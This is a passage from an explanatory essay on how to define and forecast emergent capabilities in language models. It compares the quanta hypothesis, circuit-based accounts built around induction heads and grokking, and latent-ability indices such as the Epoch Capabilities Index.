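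This fits the data but makes the hypothesis hard to refute. A sudden drop in the loss on a token counts as evidence for a quantum, and a smooth decline can always be attributed to a large number of quanta with small effects. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they accept that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. In a January 2026 essay, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*, Michaud conceded that no clean experiment could falsify the original hypothesis.

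### Looking for quanta in a language model

Finding the quanta directly could avoid this problem, and Michaud and colleagues tried to do so with gradients. The gradient for a token lists how much a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on that token. If a network uses the same mechanism to predict two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions. Tokens with similar gradients may therefore depend on the same quantum.

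The method takes a lot of computation, so they applied it only to the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters. They chose 10,000 tokens to which the model gave a probability of more than 90 per cent, reasoning that it must have some mechanism for predicting these tokens and that they are more likely to be monogenic. They left out tokens that the model could predict by copying a phrase from earlier in the text, a very common skill that researchers attribute to components called induction heads. Then they measured the angle between every pair of gradients and used the results to group the tokens with spectral clustering, an algorithm that sorts items into a chosen number of groups by similarity.

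Many of the 400 clusters made sense to a human reader. In one, the model continues a numbered list, and the right answers are different numbers. In another, it predicts the line break in text with a fixed line length. Most clusters consist of a single token, such as a particular punctuation mark, but the model usually predicts it for the same reason each time. A model trained on simple children's stories gave similar results, including a cluster for "time" after "Once upon a" and one for the comma after an opening phrase such as "A few moments later".

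Other clusters had no clear meaning. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) raises the practical objection that the quanta researchers discover often don't correspond to skills people can interpret. An uninterpretable cluster might still be a real unit of learning, but it would be little use to a forecaster. The method also works only on tokens the model already predicts well.

The clusters allow a rough test of the theory, because their sizes should reflect use frequencies. Given the exponent measured on the Pythia models, cluster size plotted against rank on logarithmic axes should have a slope of about −1.08. Michaud and colleagues found a slope of about −1.24, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more, and regard this as compatible with the theory. However, they hoped to confirm the amount by which the slope's steepness exceeds 1, which is predicted to be 0.083, less than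 half the uncertainty. They also tried the method on multitask sparse parity, where the true slope was −1.4, and got about −1.1. The −1.24 slope is mildly encouraging for the theory, but it is also compatible with a wide range of other use frequencies.

### What the scaling law can show

The theory also makes predictions about loss that don't depend on identifying any quanta. The original version treats parameters and data as separate limits on what a network can learn, though in practice a larger model also gets more out of the same data. In the 2026 essay Michaud derived how the number of quanta depends on each resource when the other is unlimited. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, combined the two results into a single formula:

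L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

where U is the number of distinct tokens in the training data, and E, A, B and α are constants fitted to the results. The expression in brackets is roughly one over the number of quanta the model can learn.

They compared the quanta formula with the Chinchilla law, a standard formula that adds separate terms for parameters and data. The Chinchilla law implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for every size of model, whereas the quanta formula implies that it helps a large model more, because a small one has no room for the additional quanta. To test this, they trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on between 100 and 400 million distinct tokens, going over the data several times. Extra data helped the larger models more, as the quanta formula implies.

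They then fitted both formulas to the runs with up to 300 million tokens and predicted the loss at 400 million. The typical error was 0.031 for the Chinchilla law and 0.015 for the quanta formula, which has one fewer constant to fit. A modified version, with an extra constant that sets how sharply a model goes from being short of parameters to being short of data, reduced the error to 0.006. The ranking was the same on another research group's results. The quanta formula clearly did better in this setting, though the models are small and the predictions reached only a third beyond the largest dataset in the fit.

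This is evidence that models learn many things in order of usefulness, with parameters and data jointly limiting how far they get, but not that they learn each thing all at once. Nam and colleagues' equations give the same exponents even though every skill in them grows along a continuous curve, because averaging over many skills hides the shape of each one. A power law also doesn't require a list of skills. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives one from statistical properties of text, going from the frequencies of words to the growth of vocabulary and then to the amount of information in longer passages.

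Researchers still find the model useful as a simplifying assumption. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), for example, assumes that language modelling consists of many discrete tasks and extends this idea to examine how the range of computations a network can express affects how efficiently it scales.

### Quanta that depend on one another

The order in which a network learns quanta seems unlikely to depend only on how often each one is used. Long division, for example, is much easier to learn for someone who can already subtract, no matter how often either comes up. Michaud and colleagues treated quanta as independent but acknowledged that a hierarchy of dependencies might make more sense. In September 2026, Minniti and colleagues published a version of the theory that includes such a hierarchy.

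They define a quantum as a reusable computation that a network acquires suddenly and that each example either requires or doesn't. The demand for a quantum is the share of examples that require it, which plays the same part as use frequency. Its conditional complexity is the difficulty of learning it given what the network has already learned. This covers both how much the network still has to change and how effectively training pushes it in the right direction. From an approximation to the standard training procedure, they derive that

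time to learn a quantum ∝ conditional complexity / demand

Suppose that 10 per cent of examples require skill A, which has a complexity of 20, and 2 per cent require skill B, which has a complexity of 2. In arbitrary units, A would take 200 to learn and B would take 100, so the network learns the rarer skill first. If having B then reduces the complexity of A to 5, A takes only another 50. The order of learning is no longer fixed, because each new quantum can change how hard the others are to learn.

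This is more realistic, but it makes forecasting harder. A forecaster could in principle estimate the demand for a skill from the training text, but the skill's conditional complexity depends on the state of the network at the time. Minniti and colleagues have only a rough proxy for that complexity when they study a network whose quanta they don't know in advance.

Hierarchical sparse parity extends the parity dataset to test the theory, with tasks arranged in trees. The task at the top of a tree is to compute the parity of two bits. Each task below it applies NAND, which returns 0 only when both inputs are 1, to its parent's answer and the parity of two further bits. The network receives the bits, a task label and the right answer, but no information about the tree. It can learn a child task by building on the parent, or directly as a function of all the bits involved.

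Minniti and colleagues began with 64 tasks that had no parents. As in the earlier experiment, the loss on each task dropped sharply while the average declined smoothly. The transition in the average was 22.6 times broader than that of the median task. More frequent tasks tended to be learned earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. In four further runs, with new seeds or with the frequencies assigned to different tasks, the correlation was between −0.63 and −0.77. Frequency therefore predicted the order well but left a fair amount unexplained, even among tasks of the same kind and apparent difficulty.

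Dependence between quanta gives a more precise account of polygenic items. In another experiment, each of 32 tasks again used NAND, this time to combine its own bit with a three-bit parity shared with other tasks. A network that has learned neither part has a loss of at least 0.81 bits, since the answer is 1 three-quarters of the time. If it has learned one part, the answer is determined in half the cases and equally likely to be 0 or 1 in the rest, for a loss of 0.5 bits. Learning both brings the loss to zero. On the task that Minniti and colleagues examined most closely, the loss fell to about 0.5 bits after 750 steps, stayed there, and then dropped sharply when the network learned the shared parity nearly 12,000 steps later.

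The theory predicts the height of that plateau as well as its existence, so the plateau is a stronger test than a gradual curve simply attributed to many quanta. However, the result comes from a single run, and the test was possible only because the researchers had designed the task and could calculate how much each part contributed. Nobody can do that calculation for an ordinary sentence. The plateau also doesn't prove that the network internally divides the task the way the researchers did.

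### The training mixture can change the units

The next experiment bears more directly on what should count as one capability. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on trees with only two levels and changed how often the child tasks came up relative to their parents. They compared the order of learning in 96 cases, pooled over three seeds:

- when child tasks were 1.1 times as frequent as parent tasks, the network never learned the child first;
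- when they were twice as frequent, it learned the child first in 7 cases;
- when they were five times as frequent, it did so in 73 cases.

The tasks were the same throughout. When parent and child tasks were about equally frequent, the network learned the parent and could then build on it. When child tasks were much more frequent, it apparently learned most of them directly. For further evidence, Minniti and colleagues tried to reconstruct the loss curves from two lists of units. One list treated every task as a separate unit, and the other treated a child task as available only once the network had also learned its parent. When child tasks were five times as frequent as parent tasks, the median error was 0.07 bits with the first list and 0.14 with the second. At a ratio of 1.1, the two lists were equally accurate.

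So the same ability may be a single unit in one network and a combination of two in another, depending on the data. If a developer makes a forecast from small models and then trains the large one on a different mixture of text, the large model may reach the ability by a different route, in which case the emergence of the supposed prerequisite would no longer be a useful warning. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from the order of learning and the loss curves rather than from the inside of the network. Dependence also had only a modest effect in a separate test with a deeper hierarchy of 60 tasks. Differences in frequency accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of learning time, and each extra level of depth added about 14 per cent to the learning time.

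Minniti and colleagues also recovered scaling laws from the hierarchy. The number of available skills grows with depth while the demand for each one falls, and the balance between the two determines α. When they varied the number of parameters, the measured exponents were within 6 per cent of the predictions. The results were less convincing when they varied the amount of data. In one case the predicted exponent was 0.25 and the measured one 0.29, but the measured exponent fell from 0.43 in the first half of the fitted range to 0.12 in the second, so the results did not follow a stable power law.

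### Counting the quanta in a small Transformer

Minniti and colleagues also looked for quanta in the small Transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that turns numerals into English number names, which they had trained on just 300 numbers. They estimated how much the training updates between one checkpoint and the next had helped the network predict each word. They then looked for groups of predictions that the updates had helped at the same times, with each prediction either in a group or out of it. Each group is a candidate quantum. They added groups one by one until the next would have explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in the layer they were analysing.

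This produced 13 candidates. The network acquired three almost immediately and the rest in separate bands between roughly step 250 and step 1,500. As the theory predicts, it tended to acquire the less frequent ones later. Minniti and colleagues used these candidates to build a simpler model with 36 per cent of the original's parameters. Its top prediction for the next word matched the original's 85 per cent of the time.

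The all-or-nothing candidates explained between 45 and 53 per cent of the variation in each layer, while a standard method with the same number of components but no all-or-nothing requirement explained 75 to 79 per cent. Discreteness accounts for only part of this gap, because the standard method could also represent updates that made a prediction worse, and the quanta could not. Still, the discrete units left out a good deal of what happened during training, even on a task with simple and well-understood rules.

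The number of quanta also depends on the 3 per cent threshold. A finer analysis of the same network used 22 units. Minniti and colleagues separately wrote a short computer program for number naming and divided it into 20 quanta, each a step in the procedure. They trained another Transformer to imitate the intermediate results of a model built from these 20 units, and it named 95 per cent of numbers correctly, compared with 85 per cent for ordinary training. The largest gains came on numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3,002, and on numbers whose last three digits form a number below 100. The 20 units were useful for teaching the task, but an ordinary network may not learn the same units. Minniti and colleagues have not yet established whether the recovered quanta stay the same from one training run to another, or whether the method works on natural language.

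## The view that a capability is a circuit

The evidence for quanta comes mostly from loss curves and gradients, which can show that a network has learned something but not how it works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside the network for the parts that produce a capability. If they can find these parts, the mechanism is an obvious unit for forecasting emergence.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a circuit as part of the graph of a network's computations. The nodes are either components, such as attention heads, or features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept. The edges are the routes by which information passes between nodes.

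The argument for counting circuits is that a model's behaviour has causes inside the model. A model that scores 80 per cent on an addition test may have memorised many sums or learned to carry digits, and we should expect it to cope with longer sums only if it learned to carry. We could tell which it had done from its circuits but not from its score. A circuit may also form before it has much effect on the model's answers, in which case researchers examining the network could predict a capability while every test score was still flat.

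There is some evidence that circuits form before performance improves. Barez and colleagues describe experiments on models that learn to fill in missing words, where attention heads began to follow grammatical relations before accuracy on a grammar test rose. Suppressing this structure delayed the improvement. In other experiments, circuits for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge was not improving, and performance improved quickly afterwards.

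Circuits depend partly on the tests used to find them. To find the circuit for a capability, researchers usually write a set of queries that exercise it, then look for the smallest group of components that reproduces the model's performance on them. A broader set of queries might well give a larger circuit. Other researchers trace the circuit behind a single answer, which makes the unit a single test item.

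### Induction heads

The best-known circuit continues a sequence that has already appeared in the same text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel as an example. The name "Dursleys" comes up several times, and the model reads its last two pieces as the tokens "urs" and "leys". Once the name has appeared, two attention heads in different layers can complete it the next time:

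1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, adds information to each position about the token just before it. The position of "leys" now carries a record that "urs" came before.
2. When the model reaches "urs" again, the induction head, in a later layer, looks for a position with a matching record and attends to "leys". Olsson and colleagues call this prefix matching.
3. The induction head then copies what it found, which makes "leys" more likely as the next token.

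The same steps work for any pair of tokens, so Olsson and colleagues test for induction heads with repeated sequences of random tokens, which no model could have memorised. They can also lead to wrong predictions. In the same paragraph, "Dursley" follows the first two uses of "Mrs", and the model Olsson and colleagues examined got worse at predicting "Mrs Potter" when its induction heads formed.

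"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning in 34 Transformers as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. In models with at least two layers, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, the difference grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. Even the overall loss curve had a visible bump then.

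Olsson and colleagues then intervened to check whether induction heads cause in-context learning. A one-layer model cannot build the circuit, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer. They altered the architecture so that each head could use information about the preceding token directly. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner. In small models made only of attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. For large models the evidence was only correlational. Olsson and colleagues point out that these models might have learned something more general at the same time, such as how to combine layers, which would explain both the induction heads and the in-context learning.

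### Ten runs of the same model

Other capabilities appear at much less regular times. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. The four tasks were copying a string, repeating a word from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out that in a sentence about John and Mary, John is giving something to Mary. Each test was a single passage with one correct next token. The emergence point was the first checkpoint where the model ranked that token highest.

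All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to copy, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned earlier on average, though the point of emergence varied between seeds even at the same size. The change was abrupt even when Baherwani and colleagues measured the probability of the right token, which stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step training run.

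To find out what had changed, they compared the checkpoints just before and just after the jump. Using a form of activation patching, they recorded each head's attention pattern in the later model and imposed it on the same head in the earlier model, leaving the rest of the earlier model unchanged. They ranked the heads by how much patching each one raised the probability of the right token. Patching the top 16 together recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. The earlier model could evidently do nearly everything the task required except attend to the right tokens. Patching more heads had a larger effect, so the capability was not confined to a single head. On the copying task, one of the top heads attended to the preceding token and another to the token the model had to copy, much as in an induction circuit.

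The test has some weaknesses. Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads for their effect on one passage, then used the same passage to show the effect. They also left out heads that were shifting their attention towards the first token of the text at every position, a common pattern that is hard to interpret, although many of these heads ranked near the top. And because the earlier checkpoint was the last one before the jump, patching shows what the model still lacked then, but little about what it had built up over the preceding steps.

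The most important result for the choice of unit is that copying had no single emergence point, even though different samples of the task seemed to share machinery. Within a single training run, the model learned to complete different strings at different steps. In the 410-million-parameter model, Baherwani and colleagues compared the top 16 heads for pairs of samples, using the seven runs that had learned all of them. The overlap, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, averaged 0.229, against 0.048 for heads picked at random. That is about six shared heads out of 16, where chance would give one or two.

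Baherwani and colleagues suggest that a model may have one circuit that copies and others that decide when to use it, and that it may learn the deciding circuits at different times for different samples. If so, counting the copying circuits would give one capability, while scoring each string separately would show several emergences. This is a guess, since they did not isolate the deciding circuits.

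The overlap is weaker evidence than the average suggests, because it ranged from 0.455 in one run to 0.067 in another, which is barely above chance. Randomly chosen heads are also a weak baseline. A head that attends to the preceding token probably helps with many kinds of text, so even two unrelated tasks might share many heads. Comparing the heads for copying with those for the sentence about John and Mary would show whether the shared heads are specific to copying.

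### Why attention patterns are hard to learn

Baherwani and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial tasks for which they knew the right attention pattern. In the first task, each output bit is the parity of a few input bits, and the network has to learn which ones. The loss fell in steps. At one step they examined closely, two heads had just learned which positions to attend to when computing one output bit. Networks could learn any pattern with 8 input bits, but with 32 they learned almost none within 10,000 training steps, apart from the simplest, where an output bit depends on a single input bit or on all of them.

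In the second task, each cell in a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before. A longer row doesn't make the rule more complicated, but with 512 cells the networks made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right cells, the networks began to learn almost at once. The same intervention removed the plateau in the parity task.

Giving a network more heads sped up learning on both tasks, up to a point. Baherwani and colleagues think each head searches for a pattern separately, so a network with more heads is more likely to find the right one. That could also be why larger language models acquire capabilities earlier. If so, a forecaster might use how far back in the text a model has to look, and how selectively, to estimate how hard a capability will be to learn. But all the Pythia models in the study have under a billion parameters,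 and the capabilities are elementary. Also, the artificial patterns depend on where a token is, whereas an induction head has to find a token by what came before it.

### Forecasting a run from its own precursor

If the timing varies between seeds, we can't predict from a model's size when a particular run will acquire a capability, but we might be able to predict it from the run's internals. An induction circuit has two parts, and if the previous-token head forms first, its appearance could be an early sign of the capability. In the single-author preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested this on 30 two-layer Transformers that differed only in their seeds. The models learned an artificial language in which each token depends on the one before and some sequences repeat at varying distances.

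Howe counted induction as having emerged once a model predicted repeated random sequences at least 2 nats better than it otherwise would, on two checks in a row. This happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off when a head in the first layer reached a set level of attention to the preceding token. Across the 30 runs, the order of the alarms almost matched the order in which induction emerged, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning time was 975 steps, or about 15 per cent of the training before induction emerged.

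A rule based on the overall loss, with its threshold chosen in hindsight, ordered the runs equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, when induction was already emerging. This fairly directly supports the claim that tracking a mechanism can give advance warning when ordinary scores do not.

To test whether the warning gives false alarms, Howe trained models that could not acquire induction. Ten were trained on the same language without any repeated sequences, and five had only one layer. None triggered the warning. In the runs without repetition, the previous-token head never formed because it would not have improved the model's predictions.

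Howe then designed a language in which attending to the preceding token is useful on its own. The alarm went off in all ten runs where the model could not learn induction. Howe fixed this by also requiring an early improvement in copying at the same check. The combined rule gave no false alarms on these runs and put ten successful runs in the correct order, with a median warning of 1,900 steps.

The previous-token head is part of the induction circuit but is also useful without the rest of it, so finding one part of a circuit doesn't show that the other parts will form. A forecaster who treats circuits as units also has to allow for units that share parts.

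Howe fixed the rule in advance and tested it on new runs, some with a wider model and others with a new language of the same kind. The predicted intervals contained the emergence point in 19 of 20 cases. But halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between alarm and emergence, which would have broken the rule. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction, about 84 per cent, of the time to emergence. Under a rule based on this fraction, an alarm at step 5,000 would put induction at about step 5,950, with an allowed range of 5,550 to 6,800. This second rule was right on all five runs at a learning rate Howe had not used before.

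The method requires researchers to already understand the capability's mechanism. They know what comes before an induction head, but they have no comparable precursor for most of the capabilities that worry people, such as writing malicious software. Developers also train each of the largest models only once, so they have no failed runs on which to measure false alarms. Howe found that the previous-token head came before induction in public models from three families, but each model was a single run. The ten-seed Pythia runs would be of limited help with induction because it forms between steps 512 and 1,000, and the runs have no checkpoints between those steps.

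In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) reports a similar forecast across public models. Dong fitted the relation between the precursor and induction on five Pythia models and used it to predict when induction would emerge in six others, with a median error of 5 per cent. Random heads gave an error of 42.5 per cent, no better than guessing. These results seem compatible with those of Baherwani and colleagues, since a capability can emerge at an unpredictable time for a model of a given size and still be predictable once its precursor is visible.

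Dong also proposes counting as parts of a circuit only the components that the capability cannot do without just after it emerges. Across seven capabilities in Pythia models, removing one part left a median of 17 per cent of the capability, whereas 50 to 83 per cent would have remained if each part contributed an equal share. Some of this difference follows from the definition, which selects components whose removal does a lot of damage. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment on artificial tasks in which networks already had some of the parts. A five-part circuit with three parts missing took only 1.19 to 1.37 times as long to form as a three-part circuit with all three missing. The waiting time seems to depend mainly on how many parts the network still lacks.

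### Gradual growth beneath sudden behaviour

One objection is that circuits don't emerge at a particular moment. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network to compute the parity of a few bits in a longer string. Accuracy usually stayed at chance for a long time and then rose sharply. None of a million runs succeeded unusually early, though some would have if the sharp rise came from a random search finally succeeding. The time to success depended mostly on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network saw.

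Barak and colleagues showed mathematically that, in some networks, training changes the weights for the relevant bits slightly more than the others from the start, and the difference accumulates. They tracked this progress, even while accuracy was flat, by measuring the largest change in any weight since training began. If language models are similar, the starting weights may determine much of what looks like chance in the Pythia runs, but parity tasks alone are not enough to infer this.

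In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out a complete circuit and followed its growth. They trained a one-layer Transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30 per cent of all possible pairs. Such networks soon get every training example right but fail on new ones. Much later, they suddenly get the new ones right too, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

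The finished network treats addition as rotation. It turns each number into an angle, combines the angles for the inputs a and b, and gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

score(c) = Σ α_k · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The sum runs over just five values of k, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies, and each α_k is a constant. Every cosine peaks when c is the right answer, while at wrong answers the five cosines tend to cancel out.

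This knowledge made it possible to define two progress measures, which track how far a mechanism has developed. Restricted loss is the network's loss when it can use only the key frequencies, so it falls as the circuit improves. Excluded loss is its loss on the training examples without those frequencies, so it rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit. For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the training examples. Then, until about pass 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The sudden improvement on new examples came after that, as the network discarded what it had memorised.

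So the circuit was largely in place well before the test score moved, as the view predicts. But it grew gradually over some 8,000 passes, so anyone who wants an emergence point has to choose a threshold, as with a benchmark. A defender can reply that a unit has to be countable but needn't arrive all at once, just as a bridge is one bridge even though it takes years to build and carries no traffic until the end. That seems right, and it makes the circuit view compatible with both gradual and sudden emergence, unlike the quanta hypothesis.

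The complaint that progress measures come too late is harder to answer. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished circuit to know which frequencies to track, and they acknowledge that they had no way to predict when the jump would come. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) applies the same method to a wider class of mathematical operations and finds the same three phases, so the pattern isn't limited to one task, but these are still toy problems. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective. Howe's tests on new runs are an exception, but they cover only one capability.

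### How many mechanisms are there?

Circuits are also hard to count. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied does the same calculation at five frequencies, and removing any one of them seriously harms its performance. One could call this a single circuit for addition, or five circuits whose results the network adds up.

Induction raises the same problem because models usually have several induction heads. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* investigates why they have more than one and how the heads depend on each other. Barez and colleagues report that, in controlled settings, many heads develop this behaviour gradually and their contributions largely add up, so the sharp change comes from the total. A forecaster who watched only one head might therefore not see a sudden change.

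Induction heads may not all do the same job, either. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words by meaning. The first kind matters for repeating nonsense, and the second for tasks such as translating a word. Switching off the token-copying heads made models paraphrase text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. "Induction" may therefore be two capabilities that usually operate in parallel.

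The parts of a circuit can also change while the capability remains. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) looked for induction heads at a series of checkpoints in three models with about a billion active parameters each. The heads in the circuit when it first formed overlapped with the final set by only 0.29 to 0.33, on the measure Baherwani and colleagues used. Some early heads stopped doing induction, and other heads started later. A list of heads is therefore a poor way to identify a circuit across a training run. The procedure the circuit carries out would be a better way, but a procedure can be described in more or less detail, and the number of circuits depends on how much detail is used.

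This problem is worse for researchers who use features instead of heads. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. When they enlarge the dictionary, one feature often splits into several. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for "bank" that splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. A specific feature can also take over cases from a general one. For example, a feature for words starting with S may not respond to "short" because "short" has its own feature. Two autoencoders with the same design and training data often share fewer than half their features if their random seeds differ.

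Barez and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts lie along curved surfaces, or manifolds, in the space of a model's activity, rather than along straight directions as in the simplest picture. The addition network, for example, places its numbers around circles. A method that looks only for straight directions could presumably cut such a circle into many pieces or few, and neither count would be correct, because these features are not separate items.

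A defender of the circuit view can accept all this and still test any proposed part. Barez and colleagues suggest checking whether removing a feature removes the behaviour, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether it affects anything else. A part that passes these tests is useful to a forecaster even if another researcher would have divided the network differently. Howe's forecasts, for example, needed one head and one behavioural sign, not an inventory of the whole network. Barez and colleagues also describe work that trains a language model together with its autoencoder and forces the features to be as distinct as possible. This makes the list of features for a given pattern of activity unique, but only in a model that the researchers have altered to make its features easier to count.

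## The view that a capability is a position in a low-dimensional space

To count circuits, researchers have to decide where one part of a network ends and another begins. Some avoid this problem by ignoring the network's internals and comparing many models' test scores instead. They find that models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation is typically 0.79 for two tests in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories.

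With correlations this strong, a few numbers per model can summarize most of the table. On this view those numbers, the latent abilities, are the model's capabilities. They give its position in a space with few dimensions, and a model can do a task once its position is far enough in the right direction. A forecaster tries to predict the positions of future models and then works out which tasks they should be able to do. The main attraction is that one forecast covers many tests.

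### From a table of scores to a few numbers

Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model. If b_m is the list of scores of model m, each measured from the average for that test, the first component is the list of weights w that maximises

Σ_m (w · b_m)²

where the squares of the weights add up to one. The model's position on this component is w · b_m. The second component captures as much as possible of the variation that remains, and so on. Suppose that two tests have the same spread and correlate at 0.8. The first component is then their sum, suitably scaled, which holds 90 per cent of the variance. The second is their difference, with the other 10 per cent.

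Factor analysis starts from an assumption about where the scores come from:

x = L·f + e

Here x is a model's list of scores, f is its much shorter list of hidden factors, and L contains the loadings, which set how strongly each factor affects each test. The last term, e, covers anything specific to a single test, such as an awkward answer format. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that principal component analysis amounts to the same equation with e set to zero. The quirks of individual tests therefore end up in the components.

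Item response theory, which comes from the design of exams for people, works with single questions. A common version is

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(θ − z)))

where θ is the model's ability, z is the difficulty of the question, and d is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. If d is 1, a model two units above the difficulty answers correctly 88 per cent of the time, and a model two units below does so 12 per cent of the time.

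### Forecasting emergent tasks from weaker models

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) based a forecasting method on this kind of compression. They collected scores for 77 open models on eight benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and use of several languages. The first three principal components explained about 97 per cent of the variance, and the first alone nearly 80 per cent. The first is close to an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming.

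The models came from 21 families, each of which is a set of models of different sizes that share a training recipe. Ruan and colleagues link compute to ability, and ability to the score on a task, with two equations:

S_m = θ_f·log(C_m) + ν_f

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β·S_m + α)))

S_m is the position of model m and C_m is its training compute. The constants θ_f and ν_f vary by family, so families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute. The constants β and α depend on the task but not on the family, so a forecaster can fit the second equation to dozens of models from many developers, rather than to the three to five sizes a single family usually has.

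Ruan and colleagues tried the method on four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had classed as emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. By default, they fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, and tested it on the 30 trained with more. Many of the 47 were near perfect at arithmetic, so for the two arithmetic tasks the researchers cut the compute limit to a quarter and left GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, out of the inputs. The forecasts tracked the rise in performance on all four tasks, and were much more accurate than forecasts from compute alone. Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024, and found in September that the formulas still worked for 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters.

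The method also used weaker models' results to predict GPT-4's performance on two benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Programming scores mattered most for these predictions.

These are predictions only in a limited sense, because Ruan and colleagues predicted a strong model's subtraction score from that same model's scores on the ordinary benchmarks. The result is good evidence that the tasks are closely related, and it could save somebody from having to run the subtraction test. But a model that nobody has trained has no benchmark scores, so a forecaster must first predict its position from its compute. That requires the model family's constants, which are unknown for a new training recipe. The method also needs a few weak models that score slightly above chance on the task. If every model fails completely, forecasters cannot estimate β and α from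 the data, so the hardest tasks are as much of a problem for this method as for forecasting benchmark scores directly.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known current version of this view uses a single dimension. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the item response formula to whole benchmarks:

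score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the steepness of the benchmark's curve. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. Two models that have taken different tests can share a scale if other models and tests connect them, even if the older model would fail every current benchmark and the newer one would get top marks on every old one. Epoch AI's index now combines 41 benchmarks.

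The scale has no natural unit, so Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test. GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models improve by about 0.55 a year. This steady improvement can look sudden on a single benchmark. For example, on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 3.0 and a steepness of 4, GPT-4 would score 0.4 per cent, GPT-5 would score 20 per cent, and a model one year beyond GPT-5 on this trend would score 69 per cent.

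A forecast like this can be only as accurate as its estimate of difficulty. Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the hardest benchmarks are probably too high, because nearly all the scores on them lie on the flat bottom of the curve. The index may therefore be better for measuring how fast models are improving than for predicting when they will gain a particular new ability.

A position on the scale is also hard for anyone outside the field to interpret, so Ho and colleagues related it to the time people need for the longest tasks a model can usually complete. The index accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of this time. Extending the trend to October 2028 gives tasks that would take a person about 17 weeks, with a range from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The forecast does not cover what those tasks would involve.

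Ho and colleagues chose a single number for simplicity and accept that it cannot capture everything a model can do. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their index still accounts for an average of 81 per cent of the variation. But its errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images as well as text. Google's Gemini models show the reverse.

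Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for this pattern. The first component explains about half the variance in Epoch's data. The second is barely larger than would be expected in random data. Models score high on the second component if they do well on agent tasks but poorly on vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Claude, and the five lowest-scoring are all from OpenAI.

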